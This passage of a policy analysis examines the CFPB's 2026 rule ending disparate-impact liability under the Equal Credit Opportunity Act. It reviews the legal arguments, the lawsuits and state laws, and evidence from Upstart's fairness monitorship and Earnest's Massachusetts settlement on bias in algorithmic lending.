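ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other protected characteristics. The CFPB's main argument is that these words concern a lender's reasons, not the results of its decisions. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Central to its reasoning was a phrase that forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The employment statute in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the doctrine, similarly covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, but ECOA has no such phrase.

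The consumer group NCLC replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself, and that Congress had that case in mind. The CFPB answers that the opinion uses the phrase interchangeably with "because of", so the phrase cannot be given much weight.

Opponents of the rule have a stronger argument based on section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which is very close to ECOA in wording and subject. Section 805 forbids discrimination in home loans "because of" race and does not mention effects, but the Court in *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers disparate impact too. The CFPB distinguishes the two laws by citing section 805's exemption for appraisers, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. It finds no equivalent exemption in ECOA.

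Opponents also cite ECOA's punitive damages clause, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation "was intentional" and so seems to imply that some violations are not. The CFPB says the clause may refer to degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that the clause applies to the whole act, including the duty to send notices, which a lender can break by accident.

The legislative history favors opponents of the new rule. The Senate committee reporting on the 1976 amendments wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. A House report supported the same reading. Because of these reports, the Federal Reserve, which was then responsible for Regulation B, added the effects test in 1977, and the test remained there for nearly 50 years. Some supporters of the new rule object that the reports came two years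 after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination. But Congress reenacted all of ECOA in 1976, so the reports concern the law as it now stands.

The CFPB replies that committee reports cannot supply what the text lacks. The reports therefore matter only if "discriminate on the basis of" could mean more than intentional discrimination. The ruling on section 805 suggests that it could, in which case the reports are strong evidence for the older reading. Earlier decisions don't help much. The Ninth Circuit accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA in 1982, and the Fifth Circuit did so in 1987, though the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment on other grounds. The CFPB notes that neither court analyzed the text. Two other appeals courts have assumed that such claims exist without deciding the question.

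In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which leaves the question to judges. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Even a borrower who wins that argument may recover nothing for past decisions, because section 706(e) protects lenders who followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

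### Proxies that nobody chose

The new official comment still bans neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic, if someone "designed or applied" them with the intention of favoring or harming people because of that characteristic. But a model can use a proxy without anyone intending it. Given hundreds of inputs, it might learn that a combination of phone type, shopping habits and time of application predicts default, partly because that combination is correlated with race. Many lenders review inputs individually and sort them into red, yellow and green lists, but this can easily miss a combination of inputs that each look harmless.

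The lender might later discover the proxy and keep it because it is profitable. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court requires proof that an official acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read ECOA the same way, the lender could argue that it accepted the disparity as a side effect. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone cannot prove intent, but the agency left that question to the courts.

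A lender that never tests is even safer, since nobody can show that it knew. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could create legal risk. The new rule may therefore discourage the tests that would uncover a proxy.

### The lawsuits and the law that remains

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance had asked a federal court in Washington to set it aside (*National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, No. 1:26-cv-01820). According to NCLC, the group argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, that the 32-day comment period was too short and that the acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The group did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued.

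On October 29 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs alongside the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The plaintiffs also challenge the rule's limits on programs designed for disadvantaged borrowers and its narrower ban on discouraging applicants. In either case, a court could strike down the rule on procedural grounds without deciding what ECOA means.

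Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home purchase, home equity and home improvement loans. HUD proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which allows such claims.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers must rely mainly on the states for protection. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added a ban on discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. The Mortgage Bankers Association has challenged New Jersey's disparate-impact rule.

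State laws against unfair business practices offer another possible route. Under the usual federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The test would not formally require a borrower to produce an alternative model. But *Algorithmic UDAP* notes that regulators have barely explained how the test applies to algorithms, and that seven states exempt most lenders from these laws.

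## Did the CFPB's demands slow innovation or protect borrowers?

The CFPB's demands protected some borrowers, though it is unclear how many. The claim that they slowed innovation is based mostly on predictions, and the CFPB gave no measurement of lost innovation when it rejected disparate-impact liability in 2026. The best-documented case, the online lender Upstart, partly supports both sides. Upstart grew quickly while testing its machine-learning model for bias, but it left a CFPB program that would have delayed changes to the model.

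### What each side claims

Critics of the duty to explain argue that a lender unsure of getting accurate reasons from a complex model will keep its old scorecard and continue to refuse people whom a better model would approve. Their argument holds only if a better model exists, the lender wants to use it, and the duty is what stops the lender, rather than cost or poor data. Defenders claim that having to state reasons leads lenders to catch errors in their models, and that applicants understand accurate reasons and act on them.

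A lender can't be sure how a new model will affect each protected group, or whether a court would accept its justification for a disparity. Critics of disparate impact liability say this uncertainty may lead the lender to shelve the model. Defenders say liability makes lenders look for disparities they would otherwise ignore, and that good new models can pass disparate impact tests.

### The CFPB's economic analysis

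The CFPB sided with the critics on disparate impact in its 2026 rule. It had written in the proposal that "creditors may be deterred from pursuing innovative or cost-reducing policies and procedures", and in the final rule it noted that several commenters agreed. It added that liability "could impair the use of AI-driven models to expand credit access". It gave no example of a lender that had abandoned a model for this reason.

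The CFPB has to consider the costs and benefits of its rules. It expected lenders to save money on testing models for disparities, documenting the business need for their policies and comparing alternatives. It also thought they might experiment more with automated underwriting and new sources of data. It did not quantify these benefits because it knew of no data that would allow a reliable estimate. Its dollar estimates for this part of the rule cover only the one-time cost of adjusting to the change, which was no more than about $5,600 to $9,600 per lender, based on earlier rules.

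Some of the expected savings come from reducing protection, because a lender that stops comparing alternative models spends less but also stops finding fairer ones. The CFPB accepted that lenders might refuse some people more often or charge them more as a result, but it did not estimate this effect.

One commenter suggested using the agency's own examination and enforcement records. The CFPB declined, partly because settlements cover an unknown share of cases and lenders often settle without admitting wrongdoing. Settlement totals would therefore be a poor measure of harm to consumers, but these objections apply less to examiners' files, which might show whether lenders had changed their models and whom they approved afterward.

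The comments on the proposal contain more predictions than evidence. One industry commenter expected more products, more flexible standards and new lenders. Another complained that credit unions had faced shifting and unpredictable examinations. Consumer groups and state attorneys general replied that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision, so victims of discrimination need a claim that doesn't require proof of intent. An anonymous commenter expected banks' compliance programs to change little, since states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

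A consumer group pointed out a tension between the CFPB's assurance to consumers that other laws would keep lenders from changing much and its promise to lenders of savings and flexibility. The CFPB answered that the rule allows savings without guaranteeing them, and that lenders would save on examinations in any case. This answer is consistent, but it means the benefits and harms both depend largely on how much lenders change their behavior, which the CFPB did not estimate.

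### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart runs a platform through which banks make personal and car loans. It launched the platform in 2014, using machine learning and information that credit reports typically leave out, such as applicants' education. In September 2017 it received the CFPB's first no-action letter, in which agency staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under ECOA. In return, Upstart agreed to share information about its applicants, its decisions and its effect on access to credit. The CFPB said the letter did not endorse the model.

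In August 2019 the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reported some results from Upstart's comparison of its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional data and no machine learning.

| Applicants | Approvals under Upstart's model, compared with the traditional model |
|---|---|
| All | 27% more |
| Credit scores of 620 to 660 | About twice as many |
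| Under 25 years old | 32% more |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% more |

The average interest rate, including fees, was 16% lower on approved loans. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

These results support the critics' premise that newer models can approve people whom older ones refuse, although low-income applicants gained only about half as much as applicants overall. But Upstart ran the simulations itself, and the CFPB did not replicate them. The results combine the effects of new data and machine learning, so they don't show how much each contributed. The published figures also omit how many of the extra borrowers repaid.

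The comparison is weak evidence about whether regulation held Upstart back. The company had already been operating for three years when it got the letter, and the letter itself required fair-lending tests.

The CFPB also reported that the tests by race, sex and age had found no disparities that called for further analysis under Upstart's compliance plan. The tests measured whether Upstart's model produced larger disparities than the traditional model, so Upstart's model could pass while leaving a wide gap between groups. In a hypothetical example, the traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If approvals rise by 27% in both groups under Upstart's model, the rates become 63.5% and 50.8%, and the approval ratio stays at 0.80.

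### The same applicant from two colleges

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's use of education. KPBS (2020) reported that the center applied for dozens of loans as a fictional 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year, changing only his college. A review from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites the best-known result, that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.

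The test is good evidence that the borrower's college affected the price of the loan. It can't show how Black applicants as a group fared, because it used a single invented borrower and the model used many other factors. Upstart denied that its model discriminated but, according to the senators, did not dispute that the Howard graduate would pay more.

That July the center and the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, sent Upstart a letter arguing that its algorithm likely violated ECOA and the Fair Housing Act (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2020). In December the two groups and Upstart appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

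Upstart changed its model before the monitor began testing, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). It began grouping colleges by graduates' income instead of students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for similar colleges, the model now treats the college as 10% above average overall.

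Two advocacy groups, not the CFPB, brought about these changes, but they relied on the fair-lending laws. Upstart's adjustment also gives critics some support. Opponents of the 2026 rule complained that the CFPB had offered no example of a lender considering race to avoid liability. The adjustment is nearly such an example, although it depends on the racial makeup of a college, not on the applicant's own race.

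### The dispute over a fairer model

The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method couldn't rule out proxies formed by combinations of inputs. It also found that Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the threshold below which it began looking for alternatives.

In its third report, Relman Colfax (2022) described Model 2 and Model 4, two alternatives to Upstart's model. It measured their accuracy with Upstart's error score, which covers both default and early repayment because investors earn less interest when borrowers repay early. It would accept an alternative whose error was at most 10 points higher than that of Upstart's model.

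| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | 0.90 or above |
| Increase in loans that applicants accept | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Fall in expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% | 12.2% |

The profit figures probably overstate the loss. To calculate them, the monitor had to assume that Upstart's existing model predicted perfectly, so it counted every disagreement with that model as a mistake by the alternative. But the existing model seemed to predict too many defaults. Model 2 also identified defaulters just as well, so its extra error probably came mostly from predicting early repayment.

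In a separate experiment, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of the five subsets. The monitor had used some later loans when choosing which inputs to remove, so this wasn't a clean test of performance on new borrowers. Still, the results suggest that a modest accuracy gap measured during development may nearly disappear when the models are used.

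Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The firm instead asked Upstart to apply the same standard to future models. Upstart did not adopt this recommendation, arguing that the standard would compromise accuracy, which its bank partners and investors depend on. It did adopt nearly all of the firm's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90.

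The monitor estimated how much the error of Upstart's model would vary from one sample of borrowers to another, and accepted alternative models whose error fell within that range. Upstart compared its model and the alternative on the same borrowers, which is a more precise method. Upstart also typically requires a gain of only one point before updating its model, so it had some basis for objecting to a loss of 4.8 points.

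But a precise comparison can detect a loss that is too small to matter. The monitor warned that if an alternative has to match the original exactly, lenders will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. That seems right, because developers choose the original for its accuracy score, and most alternatives will score slightly lower. A fall in profit of up to 3.6% is large enough to matter to investors, but it doesn't prove that the business could not operate with Model 2.

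The case also casts doubt on the CFPB's 2026 claim that lenders will look for profitable ways to reach more borrowers even without the threat of disparate-impact liability. Model 2 would have raised Upstart's income, because its partners pay a fee for each loan an applicant accepts. Yet only an outside monitor, appointed after a legal threat, found it.

### Why Upstart gave up its letter

The CFPB gave Upstart a second no-action letter in November 2020, which required the company to give notice of significant changes to its model. In April 2022, Upstart told the agency that it planned to add many new variables. The CFPB wanted time to review them, and Upstart asked to end the arrangement. The CFPB said the company wanted to change its model without waiting for approval. Upstart said it asked because the agency was moving away from arrangements with individual companies. It also said of its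 years in the program that "the process and rigor has made us a better company".

This is the clearest sign in the case that CFPB oversight could slow a lender down, but the delay came from the terms of a voluntary arrangement that shielded Upstart from enforcement. Other lenders did not need the CFPB's approval to change a model, and neither did Upstart after it left the program. Upstart still grew while it was in the program, and in 2021 its bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. But one company's success doesn't show how many others gave up, and few start-ups could afford three years of outside monitoring.

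### Fintech lenders ask for clearer rules

Some of the companies that critics said they were defending wanted to keep disparate-impact liability. On June 29, 2021, Affirm, LendingClub, Oportun, PayPal, Square and Varo Bank joined the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a network of community groups, in a letter to the CFPB. According to NCRC (2021), they asked it to confirm that the doctrine applies to AI and to say how large a disparity must be to support a claim. They also asked for guidelines on when and how to search for alternatives and how much demographic data lenders may collect for testing, and for a stricter test of business need, requiring lenders to show a "substantial, legitimate, and non-discriminatory interest".

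LendingClub's head of public policy conceded the critics' point that uncertainty discourages investment, but proposed clearer rules instead of repeal, saying that with such guidance "lenders can have confidence to invest in technology innovation".

The six companies belonged to a council that the coalition had set up, so they don't represent lenders in general. American Banker's *Fintechs Seek CFPB Guidance on Making AI-Based Lending Fair* (2021) described the doctrine as "widely unpopular with financial institutions". American Banker's *Consumer advocate, fintechs urge CFPB, FHFA to adopt AI guidance* reported that four companies, Upstart, Zest AI, Stratyfy and FairPlay, joined the coalition when it sent regulators a similar request in 2024. FairPlay sells fairness testing to lenders, so it would gain from a clear duty to test.

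Consumer groups were unhappy with the uncertainty too. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) complained that CFPB staff had repeatedly told companies to search for fairer models but had never put that expectation in writing, and that compliance was "inconsistent at best". The CFPB could have answered much of the innovation complaint by publishing a standard. Its 2026 rule removes one source of uncertainty, but lenders still face state laws that differ from the federal one. The agency agreed that this may burden small lenders more.

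### What examiners and Massachusetts found

CFPB examiners can inspect a lender's models and records, and the agency published findings from such examinations in *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025). According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), examiners found disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at certain credit card lenders. Some scoring models contributed to these disparities across several cards. The examiners told the lenders to search for less discriminatory models, and the CFPB also called for rigorous testing of the reasons lenders give in adverse action notices.

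These findings support the defenders' claim that oversight uncovers disparities, but a disparity alone does not show that the lender broke the law or that a fairer model was available. To show that borrowers benefited, the CFPB would have to report what the searches found and whether the lenders switched models.

In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change its practices. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. The office said that one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms.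 It also alleged that a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, to adopt written policies on AI and to report regularly to the state. These are concrete protections, and the state won them without banning AI lending. But the case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, and the state didn't estimate how many applicants had lost loans or paid more.

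The state also alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate adverse action notices, and that these kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. This is the most direct evidence here that enforcing the duty to explain can expose errors. It doesn't show that applicants who receive accurate reasons understand and act on them, which is the other half of the defenders' claim.
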